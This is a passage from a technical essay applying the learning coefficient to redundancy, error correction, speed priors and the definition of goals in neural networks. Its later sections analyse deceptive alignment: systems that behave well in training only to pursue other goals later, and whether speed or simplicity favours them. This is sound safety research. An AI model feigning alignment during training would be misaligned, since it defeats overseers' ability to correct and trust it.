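A second neuron whose outgoing weight is zero has no effect on the output. It adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient because that weight has to stay at zero. Its incoming weight can take any value and adds nothing.

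If the two neurons are copies that each supply half the output, their outgoing weights must add up to one and their incoming weights must average one. Each condition adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. Changing the share of the output that each neuron supplies doesn't change the loss, so it adds nothing. In the remaining direction, one incoming weight rises by s while the other falls by s. The errors then cancel to first order, leaving an error proportional to s² and an excess loss proportional to s⁴, which adds 1/4.

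| Network | λ |
|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 |
| Two neurons, sharing the work as copies | 5/4 |
| Two neurons, one of them silent | 3/2 |

In a network with two neurons, the odds that the second neuron duplicates the first rather than being unused therefore grow like n^(1/4), where n is the number of samples. This is a factor of about 32 after a million samples. Measuring simplicity by program length gives duplication no such advantage.

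Redundancy doesn't always have so little effect. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a solvable model of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. In this model, redundant heads add lasting variance to the output unless the network's method of normalising attention suppresses it. The paper contrasts this with related work on regression, in which redundant components become harmless in the limit.

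### Why correcting errors lowers λ

Murfet's *Simple versus Short* points out that tolerating errors can also lower a program's λ. The argument uses the noisy program codes described earlier, in which a universal machine draws a new sample each time it looks up an entry. Suppose one entry has a small chance ε of being wrong at each lookup. A run with b wrong lookups then has a probability of order ε^b. If the program still gives the right output whenever s or fewer lookups are wrong, the chance of a wrong output is at most of order ε^(s+1).

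The excess loss scales as the square of that chance, so it is of order ε^(2s+2) or smaller. An entry that would ordinarily add 1/2 to the learning coefficient therefore adds at most 1/(2(s+1)). Murfet's original bound of 1/(s+2) is correct but looser. For s = 1, it gives 1/3 instead of 1/4.

The simplest way to tolerate errors is to run the program several times and take a majority vote, but this takes longer. The figures below assume that each run looks up the entry once and fails if that lookup is wrong, and that the vote itself never fails.

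| Runs | Errors tolerated, s | Chance of a wrong vote, for small ε | Cost of the entry in λ | Largest ε if the squared chance may be at most 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ε | 1/2 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1 | 3ε² | 1/4 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 10ε³ | 1/6 | 2% |
| 7 | 3 | 35ε⁴ | 1/8 | 4% |

The square arises because Murfet and Troiani assume, for convenience, that the data contain random errors at some small rate μ. If the data had no errors, the excess loss would be proportional to the chance of a wrong output rather than its square, and every cost in the table would double. The posterior behaves roughly this way until there are about 1/μ samples, because smaller datasets contain hardly any errors. Tolerating errors reduces the cost by the same factor whether or not the data contain errors.

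The entries that carry out the vote also add to λ. Suppose a program uses 100 entries that contribute 1/2 each, so λ = 50. Running it three times and taking a vote reduces their contribution to 25. If the vote needs 40 more entries, all unprotected, they add 1/2 each and the total is 45. If it needs 60, the total is 55, which is higher than without the vote.

In the favourable case, λ and program length disagree. If each of the 40 extra entries takes three bits to state, the voting version's program is 120 bits longer. If its λ is lower by 5, the posterior would still come to favour it after about 2^24 (17 million) samples.

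### The machine that detects the letter A

The September 2026 revision of the paper by Murfet and Troiani has a bound for many entries at once. Choose d possible errors and assume that no others occur. If the program gives the right output despite any combination of up to s of the chosen errors, then

λ ≤ d/(2(s+1)).

They prove this by examining which terms can appear in the power series of the loss, but a rougher argument gives the same result. If all d error chances are below r, the excess loss is at most a constant times r^(2(s+1)), so it stays within a tolerance τ when r is below a constant times τ^(1/(2(s+1))). These settings form a d-dimensional cube with sides of that length, so the volume within the tolerance is at least the cube's volume.

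The λ in this bound is for a restricted model in which only the chosen errors can happen. Murfet and Troiani need the restriction because the output is the machine's final state. If any entry can go wrong, so can the one that sets the final state, and no later step can correct it. They say that the bound implies nothing about λ in the full space of codes. Adding error correction to a program may also bring unused states into use and so change λ in that full space.

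The worked example is the program described earlier that checks whether a string of one or two letters contains an A. It starts in the rejecting state on the first letter and runs for two steps.

| Reads | Current state | Writes | New state | Moves | Errors that can change an answer on their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank | reject | blank | reject | stay | Wrong state |
| blank | accept | blank | accept | stay | None |
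| A | reject | A | accept | stay | Wrong state |
| A | accept | A | accept | stay | Wrong state |
| B | reject | B | reject | right | Wrong state, either wrong move |
| B | accept | B | accept | stay | None |

Each row has five possible errors (two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves), which makes 30 directions. In 24 of them, a single error never changes an answer. Three of the other six, the wrong state on first reading an A and the two wrong moves on reading a B, affect only the string BA. Their effects on the loss overlap, so the six give only four curved directions.

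The program therefore tolerates any one of the 24 harmless errors, but not every pair of them. For example, on the string A, the first step might write a B by mistake, and the second might then look up a wrong state in the last row and reject. So s = 1, and the bound is 24/4 = 6. If all 24 entries mattered independently, λ would be 12.

The true value for these 24 directions is lower still. Only two of them involve a wrong state, in the two rows for a blank or a B in the accepting state. If those two errors never happen, no combination of the other 22 can change an answer. A string that starts with A puts the machine in the accepting state, and every row for that state keeps it there. A string that starts with B makes the machine move right and read the second letter correctly. The 22 directions therefore add nothing to λ, and the other two add at most 1/2 each, so λ is at most 1.

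Little of this reduction comes from error correction in the engineering sense. Ten of the 24 errors are in rows that a correct run never reaches, and most of the rest affect symbols or moves that no longer matter. A low λ is therefore poor evidence that a program corrects errors, since entries that don't affect the result also lower it.

### Backup heads in trained networks

Murfet left open whether neural network training favours error correction, and suggested backup heads as a possible example. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported finding these in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and a few attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because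 other heads took over. The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours networks that work without them.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the test with three name movers and eight known backups. Disabling the name movers lowered the margin between the right name and the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups caused part of the recovery. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part under any score that examines parts one at a time in the undamaged model. Researchers who test a network only in normal operation may therefore mistake a backup for an idle part.

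Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later layer increased its contribution, which made up for part of the loss.

Redundancy can also increase during training. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measured redundancy by how well a simple linear formula could predict the output of attention from information the network already had. In a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, this score rose from 0.52 at step 10,000 to 0.72 at step 300,000. We would expect this increase if redundancy carries little penalty, but it doesn't show that training favors redundancy.

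Backup heads are weaker evidence of a preference for low λ than they first appear. In Murfet's argument, the machine draws a new sample at every lookup, so running the same code again can correct an error. In a network, a slightly wrong weight is wrong every time the network uses it, so protection requires a backup with its own weights, which add to λ.

Suppose the output is wrong only when the main part and the backup are both wrong. With one weight each, the excess loss is w1²w2², which has λ = 1/2, the same as for the main part alone. If each part has k weights that all matter, λ is k/2 with or without the backup. A perfect backup therefore doesn't change λ, but it raises the multiplicity from 1 to 2. This improves its odds against a main part with idle spare weights by a factor that grows like log n, or about 14 after a million samples.

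Partial compensation doesn't lower λ either. If later layers cancel 90 per cent of the effect of an error w, the excess loss changes from w² to 0.01w², and λ remains 1/2. The range of acceptable weights becomes ten times wider, which saves a constant 3.3 bits. To lower λ, the network has to cancel small errors completely to first order. The experiments on backup heads disabled whole heads, and a backup that responds only to such large failures may not correct a slightly wrong weight.

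In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed an effect in undamaged models that more closely matches what Murfet's argument requires. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. For some directions in the network's internal state, the next layer cancelled changes one for one.

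This correction isn't built into the architecture. In a model with 7 billion weights, it was absent 5 per cent of the way through training, began to appear by 21 per cent, and then strengthened despite weight decay. It was also absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, whose designs both include dropout, so models probably don't learn it as a defence against dropout.

If a small error in a layer's weights changes the layer's output only in directions that the next layer fully cancels, the error might have no first-order effect on the prediction, which would lower λ. But Patrawala and colleagues measured changes in the network's internal state, not how changing the weights affects the loss. They interpret the corrections as part of normal computation, in which one layer produces candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones. If so, the network could have learned the corrections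 because they improve its predictions, and any reduction in λ would be a side effect.

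## Whether the measure counts computation time

A majority vote over seven runs can lower λ, but the program then takes about seven times as long. Program length doesn't count running time either. Some AI safety researchers think running time affects which goals a system learns, because a system that only pretends to share its designers' aims has to do more reasoning than one that shares them. If training favours quick computation, that extra reasoning makes the pretending system less likely. Whether λ counts running time therefore matters when it replaces program length in these arguments.

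### Priors that charge for time

Levin's complexity, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the minimum of ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. A 100-bit program that takes a million steps costs about 120 bits, as much as a 110-bit program that takes a thousand.

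Filan and colleagues build their speed prior from this quantity. Each program contributes 2 raised to the negative of that quantity, or 2^(−ℓ)/t, as given earlier.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, motivates the original speed prior by supposing that a machine with limited resources generates the data, so outputs that take a long time to compute should be rare. He postulates that the total probability of all outputs that no program can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

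Schmidhuber's procedure builds a program by tossing coins, starting with an allowance of one computation step. Each new bit of the program takes one toss and halves the allowance. Whenever the program has used up its allowance, another toss either doubles it or stops the program. A particular program of ℓ bits appears with probability 2^(−ℓ). It then needs ℓ doublings to offset the halvings and about log₂ t more to run for t steps. The probability that the program appears and runs that long is therefore roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t, so each bit of length counts twice in this prior.

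In either version, the penalty for running time can grow with the amount of data. For a program that prints n symbols in n² steps, the penalty is 2 log₂ n bits, or about 40 bits after a million symbols. This has the same form as λ log n, but the coefficient comes from the running time. Networks, however, usually take the same number of steps on every sample, so a network that is twice as slow as another has a penalty one bit larger, regardless of the amount of data.

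### The speed argument about deceptive systems

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares a deceptive AI system to an imagined Blaise Pascal who follows the Bible only to avoid hell and would rather study mathematics. Such a system has to work out that behaving well in training serves its own goal, whereas a system that wants what its designers want can skip this step. Paul Colognese's *Deception I ain't got time for that* therefore suggests that favouring programs that use less computation may help prevent deception.

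*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* conjectures that if a set of tasks doesn't require deception, the fastest program that reaches a given level of performance on them is not deceptive. "Fastest" can mean the fewest steps on average, the fewest in the worst case, the smallest circuit, or the shallowest one.

The post also reports an objection from Hubinger. If the tasks are varied enough, the fastest program may itself search for a program to run, and the fastest way to search may be to try simple programs first. The preference for speed would then bring back a preference for simplicity, and any risk of deception that comes with it.

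In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates the extra computation deception requires in a 1,000-layer network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a deceptive system needs at least ten steps to decide to play along with training, the decision uses about 0.1 per cent of the computation. The system may need fewer weights because its goal is simpler, but Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a million weights out of a trillion, or 0.0001 per cent. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal, though both could be too small to affect what training produces.

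The formal speed priors give the opposite result. Under Levin's formula, taking 0.1 per cent more steps adds log₂ 1.001, or about 0.0014 bits. A goal that was one bit simpler would outweigh this by a factor of about 700. Carlsmith's comparison requires a much steeper penalty for time, such as one proportional to the number of steps, and its result then depends on the size of the penalty per step.

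Carlsmith distinguishes two ways the extra reasoning could count against a deceptive system. It could reduce the system's reward, or training could favour quick computation regardless of reward. A reduction in reward would appear in the loss, but the free energy formula contains no separate preference for quick computation.

### Why λ leaves out running time

The volume V(ε) depends on the weights only through the excess loss ΔL(w), which measures errors in the network's outputs. If the excess loss has the same form around two solutions, they have the same λ, the same multiplicity and even the same constant c, although one may take a thousand computation steps and the other a billion.

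In the first section's example, program A takes 2^50 steps to steer the mouse and program B takes 2^10, so the time term in Levin's measure favours B by 40 bits. If the two programs had the same loss geometry in some model, a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the model's weights would give them equal probability.

In the noisy program codes, λ can even favour the slower solution. The following figures are for a single entry after a million samples, and leave out constants and the entries that carry out the vote.

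| Runs in the vote | Cost of the entry in λ | Bits saved compared with one run | Levin's charge for the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 5.0 | 1.6 bits |
| 5 | 1/6 | 6.6 | 2.3 bits |
| 7 | 1/8 | 7.5 | 2.8 bits |

Adding Levin's penalty for computation time to the free energy would not reverse the preference for voting, even with only one protected entry. With 100 such entries, voting would reduce the free energy by a hundred times as much, while the time penalty would stay the same.

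### Where time does affect the posterior

The number of layers or steps limits which solutions exist. If a model can take at most 2^20 steps, none of its weight settings can run program A to the end, but program B fits easily. Below the limit, extra steps bring no automatic penalty. If the main task takes 5,000 of the 10,000 steps in Carlsmith's example, the model can use ten more to reason about training without raising the loss. If the task takes all 10,000, those ten steps displace useful work and raise the loss. Colognese similarly argues that a speed prior that penalizes the maximum number of steps leaves room for deception on inputs that need fewer, so penalizing the average is more robust.

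Repeated computation can also change the constant c in the volume law. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by the same weight u in each of k layers, the function f(x) = x has λ = 1/2 at every depth. But near u = 1 the excess loss is about k²(u − 1)², so the range of acceptable values of u is k times narrower than with one layer. Specifying u therefore takes about ten more bits with 1,000 layers than with one, regardless of the amount of data.

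The noisy codes that Murfet and Troiani study behave similarly. Let w be the chance of a particular error at each lookup of an entry, and suppose the error at any one of k lookups would make the output wrong. For small w, the chance of a wrong output is about kw, so the excess loss is proportional to k²w². This agrees with their general formula, in which the curvature in the direction of w is proportional to the average of k² over the inputs. The entry's λ is therefore still 1/2, and the extra lookups add log₂ k bits. This conclusion is an inference from their formula, and Murfet and Troiani don't draw it themselves.

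For example, their program for finding the letter A should move right after reading a B. On the string BA, staying put instead gives a wrong answer if it happens at either of two lookups, while moving left does so at only one. Considered separately, the first error does the same damage as the second when it is half as likely, which is a difference of one bit.

Unlike Levin's penalty, this one counts only the lookups at which an error matters, so a million steps at which errors are harmless add nothing. It also applies to each entry separately. If ten entries matter independently and each has a thousand critical lookups instead of one, the penalty grows by about 100 bits, whereas making a program a thousand times slower adds ten bits under Levin's formula.

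A program can't avoid the penalty by finishing early, because Murfet and Troiani read the answer after a fixed number of steps, t. On the string B, the program moves past the letter in the first step and then waits on a blank square in the rejecting state. An error at any waiting step puts it in the accepting state, where it stays. By the same reasoning as before, the entry that keeps it rejecting has one critical lookup if t is 2 and 1,000 if t is 1,001. A larger t therefore increases the penalty, even though the program does no more useful work.

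Murfet and Troiani fix the time limit t for simplicity and acknowledge that this is a limitation. They suggest that a more principled reason for fixing it would be an argument that machines that don't halt reliably are exponentially improbable under the posterior. No such argument exists yet, so the posterior in their model depends on the experimenter's choice of t.

Designers can also penalize time directly by subtracting a small amount of reward for each token the model writes. If one solution writes Δ more tokens on average than another, and the penalty per token is c in the units of the loss, the penalty adds ncΔ to its free energy relative to the other's after n samples. This grows faster than any difference in λ log n. Running time itself enters through the loss, but the penalty can also change λ, because weights that affect only the length of the output could previously vary without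 changing the loss and now have to be set correctly.

### Single passes and long reasoning

In an ordinary network that processes its input once, every setting of the weights requires the same number of multiplications, so a deceptive solution takes no longer to run than an honest one. Its extra reasoning uses capacity that could have done something else, but this affects the posterior only if it raises the loss or changes the geometry around the solution. A separate penalty for running time would be the same for every solution and cancel out of the odds.

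A model that writes out its reasoning can take a different number of steps for each solution. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, treat such reasoning as a computation that continues until the model is ready to answer. They consider tasks where a program can check a proposed answer, so that trying every possible answer eventually succeeds. They build on a result of Levin and Solomonoff that one universal solver can handle any such task in time

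T ≤ 2^(ℓ(A)) · T(A),

where A is the best solver for the task, ℓ(A) is its length in bits and T(A) is its running time. If A has 30 bits and takes 1,000 steps, the bound is about a trillion steps. If training lets the model describe A in ten fewer bits, the bound falls to about a billion.

On this account, the benefit of learning is that it saves time. Achille and Soatto prove that without a penalty for time, brute force can do as well as possible without learning anything. A system that optimises its time must learn at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up, so a thousandfold speed-up requires about ten bits. They also prove that the speed-up can't exceed 2^K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the tasks, so learning can't save much time when that process is very simple.

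This has an awkward consequence for λ, which Achille and Soatto don't discuss. Weights that carry out a blind search need to store little about the task, so they may well have a lower λ than weights that encode a fast method. Suppose λ is 20 for the search and 60 for the fast method, and both always reach the right answer. If the constants and multiplicities are equal and training doesn't penalize length, the posterior odds in favour of the search are about e^553 to one after a million samples. A length penalty that raised the search's average loss by 0.0006 would reverse the odds.

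The same penalty would count against a deceptive model that wrote extra reasoning about its training, but only while it kept doing so. Carlsmith and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* point out that memory weakens the speed argument, because a model can store its conclusion and reuse it. If it stores the conclusion in its weights, this adds to the model's description length rather than its computation time. Carlsmith adds that training might then keep the habit of performing well and remove the goal that led to it.

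Whether to add a speed term to λ therefore depends on how the model runs and whether training penalises computation time. For a single pass through a fixed network, the architecture already limits that time. For a model that can write reasoning of any length, any time penalty in the training objective belongs in the loss. Without one, λ gives no reason to expect the quicker of two equally accurate solutions. Anyone who still claims that training favours the quicker solution has to add a separate speed term and provide evidence for its size.

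## Assigning goals and concepts to regions of weight space

The comparisons so far assumed that someone could say which weights seek the corner and which seek the cheese. But λ belongs to a point or region of weight space, while people describe goals in words. To compare two goals by free energy, one has to supply the following for each:

1. a rule that says which weights count as having the goal
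2. the lowest loss among those weights
3. the region's λ, which is the smallest local coefficient among the weights with that lowest loss

The smallest coefficient in a region determines the region's λ, because the weights around the point with that coefficient keep the largest share of the volume as the tolerance shrinks. In the earlier three-weight network, a region that contains both kinds of exact fit, with coefficients of 1 and 3/4, has λ = 3/4.

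A vague goal therefore can't have a higher λ than a precise goal it includes, provided the lowest loss is the same for both. "Go somewhere near the corner" covers all the weights for "go to the corner" and more, and the extra weights can lower the minimum λ but can't raise it. Describing one goal loosely and its rival strictly thus makes the first look simpler.

With finite data, one loss and one λ may not be enough to describe a region. If the simpler solution A and the better-fitting solution B from the earlier example both count as corner-seeking, the region's free energy follows A's until about 670,000 samples and B's after that.

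### Regret in place of loss

People usually discuss goals in connection with reinforcement learning, where the data contain rewards instead of right answers. Elliott and colleagues therefore had to construct a posterior for this case. Their data are n complete episodes. The cost of an episode is the best expected reward from its starting position minus the reward the agent actually got, and they treat this cost as a negative log-probability. The posterior is then proportional to

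φ(w) · e^(−n·G_n(w)),

where G_n(w) estimates the average regret of the policy with weights w. Earlier versions of the agent produced the episodes, so the estimate has to correct for this. It multiplies each episode's cost by the probability that w would produce the episode, divided by the probability that the earlier version would.

The usual free energy formula then holds to leading order around a best policy, with G_n replacing the training loss and λ calculated from the regret.

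The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if every action has a deterministic outcome and the network can express an optimal policy, but it can fail when outcomes are random. For example, if the only reward is a reward of 1 behind a door that opens half the time, the best expected reward is 1/2, but an episode in which the door opens can earn 1. A policy that is only locally best, such as corner-seeking when the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, must also satisfy a separate noise condition, which has to be checked for each case.

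Regret has no natural unit, so the scale of the rewards affects when the posterior switches between policies. Suppose the optimal policy's λ is 300 higher than a rival's and its regret is 0.1 lower. By the formula, the posterior switches to the optimal policy at about 31,000 episodes. If the designers double every reward, λ stays the same but the gap in regret doubles, and the switch comes at about 14,000 episodes.

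### Behaviour on every input

One rule counts weights as having a goal if the network acts as that goal requires on every possible input. Elliott and colleagues could apply it because their simplified cheese game has only 14,520 states. In each state, the policy gives a probability to each of four moves, and a goal requires some of these probabilities to be zero. A cheese-seeker, for example, never moves away from the cheese. They counted a network as having a goal if the distance between its policy and the nearest policy that meets the requirements was less than 15 per cent of the largest possible distance.

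Some tolerance is unavoidable because networks like this one give every move at least a tiny probability, so no weights meet the requirements exactly. But a cutoff above 16 per cent exceeded the distance between two of the behaviours, and the rule detected the later one too early.

The researchers trained 25 networks with the cheese anywhere in 60 per cent of episodes and in the corner in the rest. The networks typically went through these stages:

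| Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

"Seeks the corner" could describe either of the first two behaviours, although their mean estimates differ more than fourfold. The overall size of the weights varied by no more than about 10 per cent, so this variation is unlikely to explain the differences.

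The same behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. In every run, the estimate gradually fell during the cheese-seeking stage while the policy hardly changed. The region's λ is the lowest value among its best weights, so even a perfect measurement at one of those weights gives only an upper limit. The figures of 126 and 329 are therefore at best upper limits, so they don't establish which region has the lower λ.

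Nobody could check every input to a language model. The Pythia models use 50,304 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens.

### Behaviour on chosen test inputs

In practice, researchers choose some test inputs, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the cheese in a maze. Classifying networks by their behavior on those inputs groups together networks that would behave differently on other inputs, or that behave alike for different reasons.

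Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, using automata, which are simple machines that read a string once from left to right. Each automaton has five internal states. Each string consists of either As and Bs or 0s and 1s, and the machine should accept it if it contains an A or a 0. They examined 38,019 machines that give the right answer on all 28 strings of up to three symbols. Some of these machines use separate intermediate states for accepted and rejected strings, while others use the same states for both.

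Passing the tests doesn't guarantee the right behaviour on longer strings. For example, a five-state machine that permanently rejects after reading three Bs passes all 28 tests but wrongly rejects BBBA.

A goal may also be only a tendency, as in the maze network Mini and colleagues studied. They used three distances in the maze to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner, and were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. A rule that requires a network to pursue the same goal in every situation would exclude this one.

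A threshold would include it, but the result would then depend on the choice of tests. Suppose a network reaches nearby cheese 95 per cent of the time and distant cheese 40 per cent of the time, and the threshold is 60 per cent overall. The network passes with 84 per cent if four-fifths of the test mazes have nearby cheese, and fails with 51 per cent if only one-fifth do. If such networks pass, the λ of "cheese-seeking" might come from a network that usually fails to reach distant cheese.

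### Internal mechanism

A third rule is to look inside the network for a part that represents the goal and steers behaviour towards it. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through their network tracked the cheese. A channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze.

To test the channels, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move where the routes divide in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The researchers could often send the mouse to a place they chose by changing one of 32,768 numbers.

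However, moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other, unidentified cheese-seeking mechanisms. The network also often ignored the cheese despite having these channels. A rule that required only a cheese-tracking part would count it as a cheese-seeker even in the mazes where it goes to the corner. The rule also can't depend on particular channels, because swapping two channels along with their connections doesn't change the function or λ.

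For arguments about what an agent will do in new situations, it is better to define the region by behaviour than by mechanism, over a stated set of inputs and with a stated tolerance. Mechanisms still matter for finding the region's λ, which requires searching among the different ways of producing the behaviour.

### Goals that agree on every training input

If the cheese is always in the corner, both goals have the same optimal policies in every training maze. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this as goal-environment ambiguity. So there is only one set of optimal weights, and both goals correspond to regions within it.

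Both goals also have the same regret function near these weights, so the two regions can have different coefficients only if the network computes its training behaviour differently in each.

The earlier loss w1⁴w2², with λ = 1/2 along the w1 axis and 1/4 along the w2 axis, shows how this can happen. Let both weights lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that outside the training mazes the mouse goes to the corner if w1 is larger than w2 in absolute value, and to the cheese otherwise. The fits on the w1 axis are then corner-seeking and those on the w2 axis are cheese-seeking.

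The two regions touch where the axes cross, so the λ of corner-seeking depends on where the rule draws the boundary.

| Weights that count as corner-seeking | λ | How the odds for cheese-seeking grow with n samples |
|---|---|---|
| w1 larger than w2, and at least 0.1 | 1/2 | n^(1/4) |
| w1 larger than w2 | 1/3 | n^(1/12) |
| w2 at most 0.1 | 1/4 | They don't grow |

The value of 1/3 comes from the crossing itself, when only the volume on the corner-seeking side is counted. The last rule includes some of the cheese-seeking fits near the crossing, so corner-seeking gets the lower coefficient of those fits. After a million samples, n^(1/4) is about 32 and n^(1/12) is about 3, so a small change in the definition of a goal can change the odds tenfold.

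Elliott and colleagues have some evidence that implementations differ in this way in a real network. They re-estimated λ for their trained networks using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third behaviours in their experiment both have zero regret. The estimates often jumped or changed slope when a network switched from one behaviour to the other. But they varied much more than the original estimates, both within and between runs, so they don't reliably show which goal has the lower coefficient. *Patterning* studies a similar ambiguity in transformers that classify strings of brackets. Checking that the brackets nest properly and checking only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets match both give perfect results on the training data.

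### Coefficients for parts of a network

A concept such as the cheese's location may correspond to only part of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines the local learning coefficient in two ways. One fixes all the weights outside a chosen part and measures how fast the volume of acceptable weights within it shrinks. The other lets all the weights vary but calculates the loss on different data. The two can be combined.

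The coefficients of the parts don't necessarily add up to the coefficient of the whole. If the excess loss is (w1 + w2)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 on its own, and the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2. If the excess loss is w1²w2² and both weights are zero, each has a coefficient of 0 on its own, but the two together have a coefficient of 1/2. The second example is the earlier case of a main part with a perfect backup. Either part can vary freely while the other works, so a low refined coefficient doesn't prove that a part is unimportant.

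Wang and colleagues estimated refined coefficients for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer language model over 50,000 training steps. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves, the groups matched the heads' functions, which they had identified separately. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as closing brackets, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many short phrases, which agrees with an intuitive idea of description length.

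Two of the heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. At the end of training, their coefficients were nearly identical when measured on ordinary training text, but one was significantly higher when measured on code. Disabling that head mainly hurt predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which suggests that it had partly specialised in code. That head had also developed several thousand steps later than the other. Wang and colleagues have some confidence in the ranking of such estimates but can't guarantee their values.

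The learning coefficient is hard to apply to goals when it is computed on data other than the training data. In mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, small changes to a corner-seeking network's weights may reduce its regret, in which case the weights are not at a minimum and the coefficient is undefined. Measuring departures from the network's current behaviour instead of its regret would avoid this problem. The result would indicate how precisely the weights must be set to preserve that behaviour, but it would not be the λ that determines the posterior in training.

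### How a part responds to a shift in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced a related measure called a susceptibility. Mix a small share h of new data into the training data, and let φ be the rise in the original loss when only the weights in one part vary. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. It equals

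−Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L is the original loss, L′ is the loss on the new data, and Cov is the covariance over the tempered posterior. Researchers can therefore estimate it by sampling weights around the trained network, without retraining on the new data.

Suppose a part has one weight v, with an excess loss of v² on the original data and 4v² on the new data. If nβ is 10, the average of v² is 0.05. Replacing 10 per cent of the original data with new data narrows the posterior over v, and the average falls to 0.038. This fall makes the susceptibility negative, which Baker and colleagues interpret as a sign that the part helps to predict the new data. For single tokens, they first subtract the average susceptibility over all tokens and interpret a positive result as a sign that the part suppresses the token.

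They describe a susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the learning coefficient, λ. But in this example λ is 1/2 for every h, so the susceptibility measures a change in sensitivity that λ does not capture.

Baker and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They arranged the susceptibilities in a table of tokens against heads and looked for the main patterns of variation. The strongest pattern was much the same across all heads and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95.3 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 per cent in the second.

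The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent of the variance, but in all four training runs examined it separated the five heads of the induction circuit (the two induction heads and three that supply them with information) from the rest. *Patterning* then used this pattern to choose which tokens to give more or less weight in training, and could make the circuit form earlier or later. So even a pattern that accounts for little of the variance can identify a mechanism whose formation can be sped up or delayed by reweighting the training data.

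Researchers know exactly how the automata work, so they can use them as a check. Snikkers and colleagues proved that if a machine uses separate intermediate states for accepted and rejected strings, certain blocks of its table of susceptibilities have a rank of at most two, meaning that every column in such a block is a combination of the same two columns. In their experiments the converse also held, so the ranks identified exactly which machines kept the states separate. All the machines gave the same answers on the 28 test strings, so those answers could not reveal this difference.

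In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to concepts. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a Pythia model with 14 million weights and grouped tokens that drew similar responses from the attention heads. They found 510 interpretable clusters, including words for logical implication, such as "thus" and "therefore", and opening brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations of a larger Pythia model. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

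These clusters are mostly patterns of grammar, notation and code, which are much easier to recognise than a concept such as honesty. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) moves closer to goals by applying susceptibilities to reward models, which learn from people's preferences and score an agent's outputs during its training. It calculates a covariance for every training pair and uses these to reweight the pairs for retraining, to try to remove biases from the reward model.

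## Simplicity and counting arguments about goals, restated with the learning coefficient

Estimates of λ require a trained network, but the best-known arguments about deceptive AI concern systems that nobody has built yet. People who make these arguments usually compare program lengths or count possible goals. If λ replaces those measures, some premises still hold, while others fail or become empirical questions.

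### The simplest deceptive goal

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of system that behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned system has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned system has a pointer to that goal, such as "whatever this person wants". A deceptive system has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well only so that it can pursue that goal later. Hubinger treats each system as a world model, a planning procedure and a goal, and argues from these premises:

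| | Premise | With λ in place of program length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three kinds do equally well in training | An empirical question under either measure |
| 2 | They need the same world model and planning procedure, so only the goal differs in complexity | Fails as a general rule |
| 3 | The simplest system of each kind is a good guide to the whole kind | Survives, to leading order |
| 4 | A deceptive system can have any long-term goal, so its goal can be simpler than the intended one | Becomes an empirical question |
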